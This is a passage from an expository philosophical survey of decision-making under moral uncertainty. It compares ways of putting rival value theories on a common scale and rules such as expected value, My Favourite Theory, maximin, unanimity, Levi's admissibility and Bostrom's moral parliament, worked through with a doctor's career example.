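In the second case, Greg and two chimpanzees have the same illness, and Susan has one vial of medicine. She gives equal credence to the view that chimpanzees' welfare has no moral value and the view that it matters as much as a human's. Giving Greg the whole vial is worth 100 on both views. (MacAskill's table lists 0 if chimpanzees matter, apparently by mistake, since Greg would still recover.) Giving it all to the chimpanzees is worth 0 on the first view and 200 on the second. Splitting it would almost cure Greg and half cure each chimpanzee, which is worth 99 on the first view and 199 on the second. The expected value is therefore 100 for giving it all to Greg, 100 for giving it all to the chimpanzees, and 149 for splitting it. Suppose that chimpanzees do matter as much as humans.

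| Sense of "ought" | Greg's condition is in doubt | The value of chimpanzees is in doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Objective | Give the drug that would cure him | Give it all to the chimpanzees |
| Subjective | Give the safe drug | Give it all to the chimpanzees |
| Super-subjective | Give the safe drug | Split it |

The usual reason for a subjective "ought" is that Susan can't use the objective one when she doesn't know what Greg has. MacAskill argues that in the second case she can't use the subjective one either, because she doesn't know how much chimpanzees matter.

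Hedden replies that fundamental moral truths may be knowable by thought alone, so Susan could in principle work them out, whereas no amount of thought would reveal Greg's condition. She may have good reason to think further, but wanting advice on how to hedge seems to him fetishistic.

This doesn't help Susan much if she has to treat her patients today. Anyone could in principle work out the billionth digit of π, but someone who had to bet on it now would be sensible to go by probabilities. Hedden accepts that an agent who runs out of time may simply have to decide, and this is when a rule for hedging would be useful.

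Weatherson objects that no standard is usable by everyone. Someone may also doubt whether to maximise expected value or follow some other rule, and a rule for settling that doubt may itself be in doubt. So every theory will eventually apply to some people a standard they reject. But a standard can be useful to many people without being useful to all of them. The subjective "ought" has a similar limitation because, as Hedden points out, people don't always know their own credences.

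The two sides therefore disagree mainly about what the standard is for. A standard for judging what someone has done can refer to values she doubts or rejects, but a standard for deciding what to do has to be one she can apply while she is in doubt. Harman would not accept that the two purposes need different standards, because she thinks Actualism already answers what a person should do given all her beliefs. But Susan can't use Actualism to decide what to do until she knows how much chimpanzees matter.

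### Whether expected value can do the job

Even if people need a rule for hedging, the most popular one may not work. Hedden argues that it fails because moral theories lack a common scale, as *Against Moral Hedging* (2015) also argues, and because some theories don't fit the rule's formula at all.

Many people think that giving $1,000 to charity is admirable but optional. If their evaluator assigns a higher value to donating than to keeping the money, maximising makes the donation compulsory. If it assigns both the same value, the slightest credence in a mild egoism that favours keeping the money means that maximising requires them to keep it, even if they are almost certain that donating is the admirable choice.

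Other theories absolutely forbid murder. They may rank any gamble with some chance of murder below doing nothing, even if the gamble would otherwise save a life. This ranking violates Continuity, one of von Neumann and Morgenstern's four conditions. Giving murder a value of minus infinity would preserve the prohibition, but the theory would then outweigh all ordinary theories, however little credence it had.

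MacAskill's thesis covers theories that only rank options but sets aside theories on which some acts are admirable but optional, so it doesn't answer Hedden's first example. These are serious objections to maximising expected value across every theory someone might take seriously, but they don't show that nobody should hedge, and they don't apply to Jane's case. Hedden allows that dominance may be an exception, though he thinks we could explain what goes wrong in such cases without a super-subjective "ought".

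### Doubts about one's own good

Weatherson extends his view to people like the doctor, whose doubts aren't about morality. In his example, Bob is almost sure that his welfare consists of health, happiness and friendship, but a colleague thinks that appreciating beauty is what counts. Bob passes a gallery on his way home and knows that he wouldn't enjoy the paintings. He would lose almost nothing by going in, and he would gain a lot if his colleague were right. Weatherson thinks it is perfectly rational for Bob to walk home anyway. By contrast, it would be irrational for Bob to risk arsenic in his own cake. Weatherson says it is irrational for Bob to endanger the things that do make up his welfare, but not necessarily those that only might.

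Bob's choice seems reasonable, but he is almost certain and has only an afternoon at stake. The doctor has credences of 0.6 and 0.4 and is choosing a career. Taking the post in the town would not be perverse, and she could take it because she already cares about both her work and her family, rather than because she wants "a good life, whatever that is".

Harman's argument about blame doesn't apply to the doctor, because it concerns what people morally should do rather than how they can best pursue their own goals. Hedden's examples of optional and forbidden acts also matter less here, since theories of what is good for someone rarely include such acts.

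Externalists accept that doubts about one's own tastes, like those of Cyert and DeGroot's consumer choosing between brands, should affect one's choices, because they are doubts about facts. The consumer also can't discover what she will enjoy by thought alone. Both points also hold for someone who is unsure what she most wants. If she asks instead which goals are worth having, Weatherson's objection applies again. The problem of scale arises in all of these cases.

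## Putting evaluators on a common scale

As Boutilier pointed out, the option with the highest expected value can change if we rescale one evaluator. If we multiply the doctor's belonging evaluator by a positive number k, the research post is worth 6, the village practice 4k and the post in the town 4.2 + 2.8k. When k is 10, for instance, these values are 6, 40 and 32.2, so she should choose the village. The town is best when k is between about 0.64 and 3.5. Below that range she should take the research post, and above it the village practice. The zero point of each evaluator doesn't matter, because adding a constant to an evaluator changes the expected value of every option by the same amount. But she can't apply the formula without some idea of what k is.

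Owen Cotton-Barratt, William MacAskill and Toby Ord give a moral example in *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*. Average utilitarianism implies that it is wrong to halve average wellbeing to quadruple the population, while total utilitarianism implies that it is wrong not to. It is hard to say which mistake would be worse, or even how to begin comparing them. Broome thinks that most theories of value are incomparable in this way, and that expected value can therefore rarely help someone who is unsure which is true.

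MacAskill is more optimistic. According to Jennifer Carr's *The Hard Problem of Intertheoretic Comparisons*, he compares value to electric charge. Our units for charge are arbitrary, but whether one object has more charge than another doesn't depend on them. If value is like this, the belonging evaluator and the same evaluator multiplied by 10 are rival hypotheses. They rank options the same way but differ in how much better they make one option than another. The doctor's question would then have an answer, though she would still need a way to find it.

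### Equalising the evaluators' influence

We can rescale each evaluator so that none has more influence just because its numbers are bigger. Range normalisation makes the gap between the best and worst options the same on every evaluator. Economists call this the zero-one rule, and Lockhart proposed a version for moral theories. Variance normalisation instead equalises the variance, the average squared distance of the options' values from their mean, by dividing each evaluator by its standard deviation, the square root of its variance.

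The doctor's evaluators assign the same three numbers (10, 7 and 0) in a different order, so both methods give k = 1 and recommend the town. They can disagree when the evaluators have different shapes. Suppose that v₁ values only option A, while v₂ values B and C equally:

| Option | v₁ (0.48) | v₂ (0.52) | Expected value, equal ranges | Expected value, equal variances |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0 | 0.48 | 1.11 |
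| B | 0 | 10 | 0.52 | 1.04 |
| C | 0 | 10 | 0.52 | 1.04 |
| D | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Both evaluators have a range of 10, so range normalisation divides both by 10 and favours B or C, because v₂ has the higher credence. The variance is 18.75 for v₁ and 25 for v₂, so their standard deviations are about 4.33 and 5. Dividing by the standard deviations instead makes A worth 2.31 on v₁ and B worth only 2 on v₂, which is enough to outweigh the difference in credence and favour A.

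Other statistics would also do. The economist Amartya Sen, arguing against the zero-one rule, mentioned a method that amounts to equalising the gap between the mean and the worst option. Sepielli asked why we should equalise the maximum and minimum rather than the maximum and the mean. The choice matters in this example:

| What the method makes equal | Size for v₁ | Size for v₂ | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
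| Best minus worst (range) | 10 | 10 | B or C |
| Best minus mean | 7.5 | 5 | B or C |
| Mean minus worst | 2.5 | 5 | A |
| Standard deviation (variance) | 4.33 | 5 | A |
| Average distance from the median | 2.5 | 5 | A |
| Average difference between two options | 5 | 6.67 | A |

Cotton-Barratt and colleagues tentatively prefer variance because they think it best captures the principle that every theory should have an equal say. They make this principle precise in two ways. The first leads to variance, range or average distance from the median, depending on which reasonable axioms we choose. The second leads to variance or the average difference between two options. Variance is the only method that both support, and each time it follows from the assumptions they consider most natural.

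However, if we delete C, which both evaluators score exactly like B, the evaluators' scores become 10, 0, 0 and 0, 10, 0. Each evaluator now has a standard deviation of about 4.71, so B is worth 1.10 and A only 1.02. Variance normalisation therefore ranks A first when C is available and B first when it isn't. But C might be the same job as B with a desk on the other side of the room, and its availability doesn't seem to give anyone a reason to prefer A.

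### The menu or every possible choice

Duplicates don't affect range normalisation, but bad options cause a similar problem. Suppose someone offers the doctor a fourth job that she would never take, which scores −90 on achievement and 0 on belonging. The achievement evaluator's range is now 100 while the belonging evaluator's is still 10, so equalising them has the same effect as setting k = 10, and she would choose the village because of a job she was never going to take.

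These problems arise because we have been measuring the range or variance over the menu. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues call this the narrow approach and show that every method of this kind can give cyclic advice. We can see why by considering choices between two options. Whatever statistic we equalise, each evaluator then puts the same distance between the two options, so the option with more credence behind it wins. Suppose an agent has a credence of one-third in each of three evaluators:

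- The first ranks A above B and B above C.
- The second ranks B above C and C above A.
- The third ranks C above A and A above B.

She should choose A over B, because the first and third evaluators rank A higher. For similar reasons, she should choose B over C and C over A.

Narrow methods also treat trivial choices as if they were important. Suppose that moving to a different office would raise the doctor's score on achievement by 0.01, a thousandth of the gap between the research post and the village, but lower her score on belonging by 5, half of the corresponding gap. Normalising over these two options makes the differences equal, so she would move because her credence in achievement is 0.6.

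The broad approach uses a single scale for all the agent's decisions. Sepielli suggested normalising over every conceivable option. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues reply that on many views an option's value depends on the menu of available options, so it may have no value outside a menu. An evaluator with no upper limit on value also has no finite range over all conceivable options. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues prefer to average the range or variance over all the menus the agent might face, weighting each menu by the agent's fundamental prior probability of facing it (roughly, how likely it was before she had any evidence).

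This seems better, since an unattractive job offer no longer changes the scale. It also reduces the problem of duplicates if adding a second desk just splits the first one's probability between them. But the scale now depends on probabilities that hardly anyone could state. It also isn't obvious why the importance of belonging should depend on how often a person is likely to face choices about it.

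### Armstrong's axioms

The researcher Stuart Armstrong worked with Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord on the same problem, treating it as one about a single agent who is unsure of its own utility function. Bargaining between people is complicated by threats and bluffing, and he wanted a case without them. His agent chooses between policies, which are complete plans for what to do in every situation it might meet. *Intertheoretic utility comparison examples*, one of his essays on the forum LessWrong, lists four axioms that all of his methods satisfy:

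- Relevant data: evaluators that agree about every policy open to the agent are interchangeable.
- Continuity: a small change in the credences makes only a small change in the combined function.
- Individual normalisation: we rescale each evaluator without looking at the others, multiply it by its credence, and add up the results.
- Symmetry: relabelling the policies makes no difference.

Further axioms distinguish the methods. Utility reflection requires that turning an evaluator upside down leave the size of its scale unchanged. Cloning indifference requires that policies which every evaluator scores alike count as one. The irrelevance axioms, which come in a weak and a strong version, concern observations that matter on none of the evaluators. If it makes no difference whether the agent sees one thing or another, ruling out one of them shouldn't change how we combine the evaluators. In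 *Intertheoretic utility comparison*, Armstrong compares five methods on properties much like these, counting every policy equally if the agent has no other way to weight them:

| Method | Reflection | Clones | Irrelevant observations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Range | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Best minus mean | No | No | Yes |
| Mean minus worst | No | No | Yes |
| Variance | Yes | No | No |
| Average difference | Yes | No | No |

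Armstrong considers the last column a big worry for variance. Suppose half of an agent's choices affect only v₁ and half affect only v₂, and each choice is between an option worth 10 and one worth 0. The two evaluators then have the same variance across policies. Now suppose that before each choice of the second kind, the agent sees whether a distant star looks reddish or bluish, with equal probability. This gives it more policies, because it can choose differently depending on the colour. Most of the new policies mix good and bad options, so they score in the middle on v₂. The variance of v₂ halves, and normalising therefore multiplies v₂ by about 1.41 relative to v₁. If the agent then faced a rare choice on which the two evaluators conflicted, this extra weight on v₂ could change which option it picks.

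Range normalisation, which Armstrong calls the dumbest of the methods, does best on his axioms. He dislikes this result because he sees no reason for the worst possible outcome to affect the scale. He is most drawn to the method that equalises the gap between the best policy and the average one, because an agent's job is to do better than chance. He notes that all five methods violate independence of irrelevant alternatives, so adding an option can change how they rank two others. He says the project failed in a sense, because no method was better than the others in every way.

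One reader of Armstrong's essay suggested giving a dollar the same value on every evaluator, much as Boutilier suggested treating utilities as sums of money, but then found a problem. On many evaluators, a further dollar is worth more when less has been spent on the cause they favour. If we spent less on such a cause, we would have to scale down its evaluator to keep the dollar's value fixed. We would then spend even less on the cause, until it got nothing. The reader concluded that the idea might work for a program learning someone's values, but not for moral uncertainty.

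### Starting from agreement or from verdicts

Statistical methods don't take into account what the evaluators are about. An alternative is to scale the evaluators using something they agree on. The philosopher Jacob Ross proposed taking a pair of options that two theories don't disagree about and using the difference in value between the options as a common unit. If a short commute is a small convenience under both achievement and belonging, the doctor could scale the two evaluators so that it is worth the same on each.

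But two points of agreement may give different scales. Suppose a short commute and a garden are each worth 1 on the achievement evaluator, while on the belonging evaluator the commute is worth 1 and the garden 2. Matching the values of the commute gives k = 1, and the post in the town ranks first. Matching the values of the garden gives k = 0.5, and the research post ranks first. Sepielli gave up a related proposal because of this problem.

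Riedener's representation theorem instead starts from the agent's own ranking of gambles that settle both which evaluator is correct and which outcome she gets. In outline, suppose that this ranking satisfies von Neumann and Morgenstern's four conditions, and that it agrees with each evaluator whenever that evaluator is certain to be correct. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem then gives a single function w, which assigns a number to each pair of an evaluator and an outcome. For any fixed evaluator, w must rank gambles as that evaluator does, so w must be a positive affine transformation of that evaluator. We can therefore describe the agent as maximising expected value across evaluators, with w supplying the common scale.

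One verdict is enough to find the doctor's k. Suppose she judges that the research post and the village practice would be equally good if her credence in achievement were 0.75. Then 0.75 × 10 = 0.25 × 10k, so k = 3. At her actual credences, the research post is worth 6, the village practice 12 and the town 12.6, so she should take the town. Her choices at one set of credences couldn't separate the credences from the scale, but the theorem also uses her verdicts about cases with other credences.

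The theorem does more to support expected value than to help anyone apply it. It shows that a sufficiently consistent agent must have some scale and gives comparisons between evaluators a clear meaning. But agents with k = 1 and k = 10 can both satisfy every condition. The doctor can use the theorem only if she is surer of her verdict in some imaginary case than in her own. She may often be, since an imaginary case can be simpler, but her verdict there could still be wrong.

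### One description of value

In a paper from 2020, Carr proposed doing without separate theories. The doctor would consider one evaluation function under the description "the correct one, whatever it is", and divide her credence between claims about how good each option is. Let u stand for whichever function is correct. Then

E(a) = Σ P(u(a) = x) × x, summed over all the values x that option a might have.

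If she has a credence of 0.6 that the research post is worth 10 and 0.4 that it is worth 0, its expected value is 6, as before. But the numbers now get their meaning from how she describes the possibilities. In Carr's examples, an act might be okay but not praiseworthy, not okay but not evil, or monstrous. The agent stipulates how far apart these possibilities are, so she never has to compare two finished theories.

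In *Normative Uncertainty without Unjustified Value Comparison*, Aboodi (2022) argues that avoiding theories isn't enough to establish a common scale. Someone might be unable to decide whether to eat fish because he trusts two philosophers, W. D. Ross and Peter Singer, whose views seem to give different answers. If he then learns that each philosopher has recommended maximising a particular function, he becomes unsure about functions rather than theories, but he still has no reason to think that the functions use the same unit.

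Aboodi contrasts him with Inti, whose uncertainty comes from her own conflicting intuitions. If animal suffering is negligible next to human concerns, she values eating the fish at 1 and avoiding it at −1. If it isn't, eating the fish is worth −6, and avoiding it is still worth −1 because her frustration at missing a meal she craves is equally bad either way. With equal credences, eating the fish has an expected value of −2.5 and avoiding it −1, so she should avoid it. She can use the same unit for both hypotheses because she constructed them herself.

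This seems right, and it means the doctor's position depends on why she is unsure. If she is drawn to both achievement and belonging, she may be able to judge how much each would matter, using one unit for both. If she is unsure only because two people she respects disagree, Carr's description of value doesn't give her a way to compare their views. As Aboodi points out, Inti could compare her hypotheses just as well if she thought of them as theories.

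Carr's later paper sets this "easy" problem aside and raises what she calls the hard problem. Some moral theories seem only to rank options, without saying how far apart they are. Carr doubts that many credible theories are like this. A theory that ranked giving $5,000 to charity above giving $4,999, and both above bombing a school, but couldn't say that the bombing was much worse, would be absurd. She finds it more plausible that a theory's values are partly indeterminate, and she represents such a theory by a set of functions. The following case is adapted from one of hers. The agent has a credence of 0.5 in each of two evaluators, and each evaluator has two precise versions:

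| Option | First evaluator, version x | First evaluator, version y | Second evaluator, version x | Second evaluator, version y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| B | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 |

To calculate an expected value, we have to combine a version of the first evaluator with a version of the second. If we pair x with x, A is worth 4.5 and B is worth 1, but if we pair y with y, A is worth 0 and B is worth 2. A rule that permits every option that is best on at least one pairing therefore permits both. If we instead pair each x with the other evaluator's y, A is worth 2.5 or 2 and B is worth 1.5 both times, so the same rule permits only A. Nothing about value seems to make one pairing correct, and solving the easy problem doesn't help because the numbers are already on a common scale.

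We could include all four pairings, but Carr thinks this would lose information. Suppose two theories assign self-realisation the same indeterminate value, and one of them also values happiness. That theory may then assign a happy and fulfilled life a definitely higher value than the other does, even if the ranges overlap. Including every pairing would add some that reverse this comparison. Carr's solution extends her earlier proposal. The agent considers hypotheses such as "this act's value is indeterminate in this way" and "it is indeterminate but definitely worse", and stipulates how they are related. She describes the improvement as conceptual rather than technical, since the mathematics could be the same.

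Carr's framework also covers precise evaluators whose relative scale is indeterminate, which may well be the doctor's situation. If k could be anything from 1 to 3, the town is best at every value in that range, so she doesn't need an exact figure. If k could be anything from 1 to 10, she can't rule out the village.

### How much the agent would want it

Makins (2025), in *Suppositional Desires and Rational Choice Under Moral Uncertainty*, proposes changing what the numbers measure. Instead of asking how much value a theory assigns to an option, the agent asks how much she would want the option, all things considered, on the supposition that the theory is true. She then weights these desires by her credences:

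ED(a) = Σ P(Tᵢ) × d(a | Tᵢ), summed over all the theories Tᵢ.

In his example, a lottery winner wants to give away a lot of money but isn't sure who should get it. She has a credence of 0.4 in an impartial theory that values giving to the Malaria Consortium at 1,000 and giving to her family at 10, and a credence of 0.6 in a theory that values them at 40 and 60. The charity's expected value is 424 and her family's is 40. Suppose, with invented numbers, that if the first theory were true she would want to give to the charity to degree 9 and to her family to degree 4, and that if the second were true the degrees would be 3 and 8. The expected degree is then 5.4 for the charity and 6.4 for her family.

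All the numbers now measure the strength of her desires, so there are no separate scales to match. The method also works for theories that contain no numbers. The Ten Commandments include no measure of how bad it is to lie, but someone can suppose that lying is forbidden and ask how much she would then want to tell a friend the truth about his singing.

Bradley has argued that comparing desires across suppositions is confused, because a supposition is a standpoint from which we evaluate things, not part of what we evaluate. Makins replies that we make such comparisons all the time. Someone can want to go to the beach more if it is sunny than if it rains. We also compare probabilities across suppositions, as when we ask whether rain in London given rain in Leeds is more likely than tuberculosis given a positive test.

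Even if Makins is right about this, the lottery winner can use his numbers only to work out how to pursue what she would care about. He accepts that she could be perfectly rational in this sense while caring too little about morality. Similarly, the doctor might know how much she would want a life among her family if belonging were what mattered, and still wonder whether she would want it enough. She would then still face the problem of scale, because she would need to know how strong her desires ought to be.

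### Tiny credences and enormous stakes

An evaluator that assigns large enough values can determine what an agent should do even if she is almost certain that the evaluator is wrong. Armstrong gives an example from population ethics, presented here with invented numbers. An agent can create either one person with a wellbeing of 10 or a thousand people with a wellbeing of 1 each. Her credence is 0.99 in average utilitarianism and 0.01 in total utilitarianism.

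| Option | Average (0.99) | Total (0.01) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| A thousand people | 1 | 1,000 | 10.99 |

The total view wins. Armstrong then adds an "exponential" utilitarianism, which multiplies average wellbeing by two to the power of the population. If the agent could create ten thousand people with a wellbeing of 0.1 each, this view would give the result a value with over 3,000 digits, so a credence of one in a trillion trillion would be enough for the view to determine the agent's choice.

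Makins calls this swamping and points out that it is inseparable from an attractive feature of expected value, its sensitivity to stakes. That sensitivity leads Martha to give up her steak because of a 10% chance that the cow matters. He distinguishes swamping from the problem of infinite values, where the formula may give no answer. For example, if an option is infinitely good on one evaluator and infinitely bad on another, its expected value is undefined.

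Range normalisation over the menu prevents swamping. It sets the gap between the best and worst options to 1 on every evaluator, so an evaluator with a credence of 0.01 can add at most 0.01 to the difference between two options. In Armstrong's example, the agent would create one person. But range normalisation also removes much of the sensitivity to stakes. With only steak and tofu on the menu, Martha would order the steak, because she has a credence of 0.9 that it is better.

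Variance normalisation offers less protection. Suppose one evaluator gives a single option on a menu of 101 a value of 1 and the rest 0. Its standard deviation is about 0.099, so after normalisation that option is about 10.1 above the others. An evaluator that divides the menu almost equally into good and bad options separates the two groups by only about 2. The first evaluator could therefore prevail with a credence of 0.2, since 0.2 × 10.1 is more than 0.8 × 2. The same can happen on the broad approach if an evaluator is nearly indifferent in most situations but assigns very high stakes to a few rare ones. That may be reasonable for a view about, say, nuclear war, but it lets a view gain influence over some choices by being nearly indifferent about most others.

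Carr's proposal doesn't by itself prevent swamping, because an agent can have a tiny credence that the correct function gives an option an enormous value. Riedener's theorem also allows swamping. The Continuity condition rules out infinite values but doesn't limit finite ones, so whether an evaluator dominates depends on the agent's verdicts. If she would never follow exponential utilitarianism at a credence of one in a trillion trillion, her scale must assign it values too small to dominate at that credence.

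On Makins's proposal, swamping affects only people with extreme desires. The lottery winner needn't want anything a hundred times more just because a theory multiplies the values it assigns by a hundred. Someone might object that anyone who sincerely judged an act to be overwhelmingly important would be overwhelmingly motivated to do it. Makins replies that moral judgments may always motivate people to some degree without motivating them in proportion to the stakes. He adds that if moral judgments did always override everything else, it would no longer seem so strange for a high-stakes theory to determine what someone does.

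An agent who finds none of these scales convincing could use rules that need no common scale. These rules avoid swamping by leaving out how much is at stake, so an agent who followed them would also disregard a serious chance of doing something terrible.

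## Rules for choosing with several evaluators

So far the doctor has chosen by expected value across evaluators. Philosophers have proposed several other rules, some of which need no common scale. We can compare them by applying each to two versions of her choice. In both versions, her credences are 0.6 in achievement and 0.4 in belonging, the research post (A) scores 10 on achievement and 0 on belonging, and the village practice (B) scores 0 on achievement and 10 on belonging. The post in the town (C) scores 7 on both evaluators in the original version and 4 on both in the variant.

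| Rule | C scores 7 on both | C scores 4 on both |
|---|---|---|
| Highest expected value | C | A |
| Most probable evaluator | A | A |
| Best worst case | C | C |
| Unanimity | A, B or C | A, B or C |
| Levi's admissibility | A, B or C | A or B |
| Bargaining | C | A lottery with a 60% chance of A and a 40% chance of B |

In the first five rows, she has to pick a post outright. In the last row, she can also choose by lottery, for instance by rolling a ten-sided die.

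### Expected value

In the variant, the research post (A) has an expected value of 6 and the other two posts have 4 each, so the doctor should take A. The usual argument for this rule is an analogy. Expected utility theory is the standard account of how to handle doubt about facts, and William MacAskill, Krister Bykvist and Toby Ord infer that expected value should be the standard account for doubt about morality.

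Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant (2025), in *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining*, think the analogy is weaker than it looks. Outcomes at a casino share a scale, while moral theories may not. They also think that someone torn between moral theories should look for a good compromise rather than a good gamble, and they complain that expected value almost never recommends splitting a donation. Suppose Jane has a credence of 0.6 in a theory on which a dollar for deworming does five times as much good as a dollar for soup kitchens, and 0.4 in a theory on which the reverse is true. If she gives d% of her money to deworming, the expected value is

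0.6 × (5d + (100 − d)) + 0.4 × (d + 5(100 − d)) = 260 + 0.8d.

This is highest when d is 100, so the soup kitchens get nothing. They would still get nothing if her credence in the first theory were 0.51, but they would get everything if it were 0.49.

This isn't obviously a mistake, though many people find it too extreme. If Jane were unsure only about which charity's pills worked, few decision theorists would object to her giving everything to the better bet. The more serious worry about expected value is that an improbable evaluator can determine the choice if it assigns large enough values.

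When evaluators are averse to risk, the rule also has the four versions described earlier. They penalise different risks because they differ in what the agent imagines knowing when she applies the evaluators: which evaluator is correct (standard), what the outcome will be (reverse), both (ex-post) or neither (ex-ante).

These four versions are only the simplest cases, and Dietrich and Jabarian show that any way of dividing up the possibilities gives another. For example, someone might imagine learning that the correct evaluator is some form of utilitarianism without learning which form. They also describe a principle, risk-impartiality, that could help in choosing between the versions. It requires the agent's overall attitude to risk to follow the evaluators she finds credible. If she is sure that risk aversion is correct, only the ex-ante version of the four applies that attitude both to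 uncertainty about outcomes and to uncertainty about value. They don't defend the principle, and they leave open what it requires of someone who is unsure whether risk aversion is correct.

### The most probable evaluator

Under the rule philosophers call My Favourite Theory, an agent does whatever is best on the evaluator in which she has most credence. The doctor has most credence in achievement, so she takes the research post in both versions of the problem. The rule needs no common scale and can handle theories that contain no numbers. An evaluator with a tiny credence can never determine her choice, and she never chooses an option, such as the town, that isn't best on any of her evaluators.

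One problem with this rule is that its advice depends on how finely the doctor divides her evaluators. Suppose she notices that her achievement evaluator combines two views, one based on discovery and one based on recognition. She gives each a credence of 0.3, and both rank the research post first. Belonging, at 0.4, is now her most probable evaluator, so the rule selects the village, although she is as confident as before that the research post is best. *The property rights approach to moral uncertainty*, a Happier Lives Institute working paper by the philosopher Harry Lloyd, gives a more extreme case. Ninety-eight theories, each with a credence of 0.01, rank one option best and another worst. One other theory, with a credence of 0.02, reverses the two, and the rule selects the option that this theory ranks best.

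A variation called My Favourite Option avoids this. The agent chooses the option with the highest total credence of being best, so the doctor adds her two credences of 0.3 and takes the research post. But when an agent chooses between two options at a time, this rule can lead to the same cyclic choices as the narrow methods of normalising.

Both rules also ignore how much is at stake. The same working paper illustrates this with a case based on an idea of the philosopher Frank Jackson's:

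| Option | First theory (0.51) | Second theory (0.49) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | −10 | 0.2 |
| B | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| C | −10 | 10 | −0.2 |

Both rules recommend A, which has a 49% chance of being terrible, over B, which is almost the best option on either theory. This seems a decisive objection unless the agent has no way to tell a near miss from a disaster. She often can tell, as in this case, where each theory by itself implies that B is close to the best option and far from the worst, so she doesn't need to compare the theories with each other.

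### The best worst case

Maximin ranks each option by the lowest score any evaluator gives it. The research post and the village practice both have a lowest score of 0, so the doctor takes the town, whether it scores 7 or 4. The rule suits an agent who has no idea how likely each evaluator is to be correct, because it uses credences only to exclude evaluators she is certain are wrong.

Maximin suits other agents badly. If the doctor were 99.9% sure of achievement, she would still choose the town under maximin, and in the variant she would give up six points she was almost certain to gain. Maximin also requires more comparison between evaluators. Dietrich and Jabarian note that the standard version of expected value needs only a common unit, whereas maximin requires comparing levels. If we add 10 to every score on the belonging evaluator, the lowest scores of the three posts become 10, 0 and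 7, so maximin switches from the town to the research post, although the order of the expected values stays the same.

Dietrich and Jabarian point out that maximin, too, has versions that differ in when the agent assesses her options. In the variant of the doctor example, she could toss a fair coin to choose between the research post and the village practice. If her evaluators are of vNM type, both assign the toss a value of 5, so it beats the town's 4. But either result gives her a post that one evaluator values at 0, so if she reapplied the rule after seeing the result, she would choose the town instead. Maximin therefore needs a further rule for whether to assess the worst case before or after a lottery is resolved.

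### Unanimity

An agent can also refuse to rank two options unless her evaluators agree. Under the unanimity rule, she may choose any option that isn't dominated, meaning that no other option is at least as good on every evaluator and better on at least one. Economists call the set of undominated options the Pareto frontier. All three of the doctor's posts are on it, and the town remains on it even when it scores only 4, because it is better than A on belonging and better than B on achievement.

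Unanimity uses neither credences nor a common scale, so its few recommendations are hard to dispute. It also fits the idea that someone's preferences can have gaps. In 2004 the economists Juan Dubra, Fabio Maccheroni and Efe Ok proved that a set of utility functions can represent a person's preferences over lotteries if those preferences meet von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions except for completeness, with a somewhat stronger form of continuity. She prefers one lottery to another exactly when its expected utility is at least as high under every function in the set and higher under at least one. Such a person may have no doubts about value, since the set describes only which comparisons she makes. An agent with several candidate evaluators can use the same structure to decide which comparisons are safe.

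The unanimity rule's weakness is that it permits most options whenever the evaluators really disagree. Even if the doctor had a credence of 0.999 in achievement, the rule would still permit the village practice. In a few cases, though, it is surprisingly strict. Kaczmarek and colleagues describe George, who has saved a few thousand dollars for his dream car when a charity asks him to use the money to save a child's life. He is confident that giving is admirable but optional, though he slightly suspects that keeping the money would be seriously wrong. Giving is permissible on both views and required on one. If we score permissible options equally, the rule selects giving however slight his suspicion, and the same reasoning applies to the rest of his spare money.

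### Levi's admissibility

The philosopher Isaac Levi held that a rational agent can sometimes act without first settling conflicts between her values. In *Hard Choices* (1986), he argues that her choice needn't be the best one, as long as it is "admissible". *Conditional Choice with a Vacuous Second Tier* defines an option as E-admissible if it has the highest expected utility under at least one combination of a probability function and a utility function, each taken from a set that the agent treats as permissible.

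In the doctor's case, we can take the probabilities of outcomes as settled and include in the second set both her evaluators and every weighted average of them. Each average is one way she might resolve her conflict. Let w be the weight on achievement. When C scores 7, the arithmetic is the same as when we varied her credence. C is best for any w between 0.3 and 0.7, A is best above that range, and B is best below it, so all three are admissible. When C scores 4, it is never best, because A or B always scores at least 5. Levi's rule then excludes the town even though unanimity permits it.

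Without the weighted averages, the set would contain only the two original evaluators, and the town would be inadmissible even at 7 because it comes first on neither.

The argument for excluding the town, C, in the variant is that the doctor can work out that it isn't the best post, however much achievement matters compared with belonging. The argument against is that she might care more about avoiding a 0 than about choosing a post that ranks first under some weighting of the two. If she may toss a coin between A and B, the toss scores 5 on both evaluators, so unanimity excludes the town as well. This supports Levi's test only if choosing a career by coin toss is acceptable. More generally, with a finite menu and finitely many vNM evaluators, an option fails Levi's test exactly when some lottery over the menu is better on every evaluator.

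Admissibility can't be expressed as a ranking of the options. With C at 4, the town is admissible against A alone (it is better if w is below 0.4) and against B alone (it is better if w is above 0.6), but it is inadmissible when both are available. No list of pairwise preferences could reproduce this pattern. Levi also lets the agent apply a second test, such as the best worst case, to the options that survive the first. With C at 7, this second test selects the town. With C at 4, the first test has already eliminated the town, and A and B tie at 0.

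Under Levi's rule, the doctor's credence of 0.6 affects her choice only if she can turn it into a restriction on w. Levi was wary of such moves. He argued that a probability judgement is neither true nor false, although it can be true that someone holds it, and he opposed assigning higher-order probabilities to rival probability judgements. Someone who extends this view to value judgements will see no proposition for the doctor to be 60% sure of, but someone who thinks that one of her evaluators is correct will probably think that Levi's rule ignores relevant information.

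### The moral parliament

In a blog post, *Moral uncertainty – towards a solution?* (2009), the philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed that an uncertain agent imagine a parliament in which delegates represent each moral theory in proportion to its probability. The delegates bargain for support on different issues and then vote, and the agent does what the parliament decides. Bostrom, who was working on the problem with Toby Ord, called the model a metaphor that seemed to get things roughly right.

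Under ordinary majority voting, delegates for a theory with 51% of the seats would win every vote and have no reason to bargain. Bostrom therefore has the delegates believe that each action's chance of being chosen is proportional to its share of the votes, although the parliament always takes the action with the most votes. If the doctor's parliament has 100 delegates, the 60 who represent achievement expect that if all delegates vote for their favourites, A will have a 60% chance and B a 40% chance. The expected scores are then 6 on achievement and 4 on belonging. The town scores 7 on both, so all the delegates have reason to agree on it. In the variant, the town scores only 4, so the achievement delegates would refuse it and vote for A. A would win, leaving the belonging delegates with 0 instead of the 4 they had expected.

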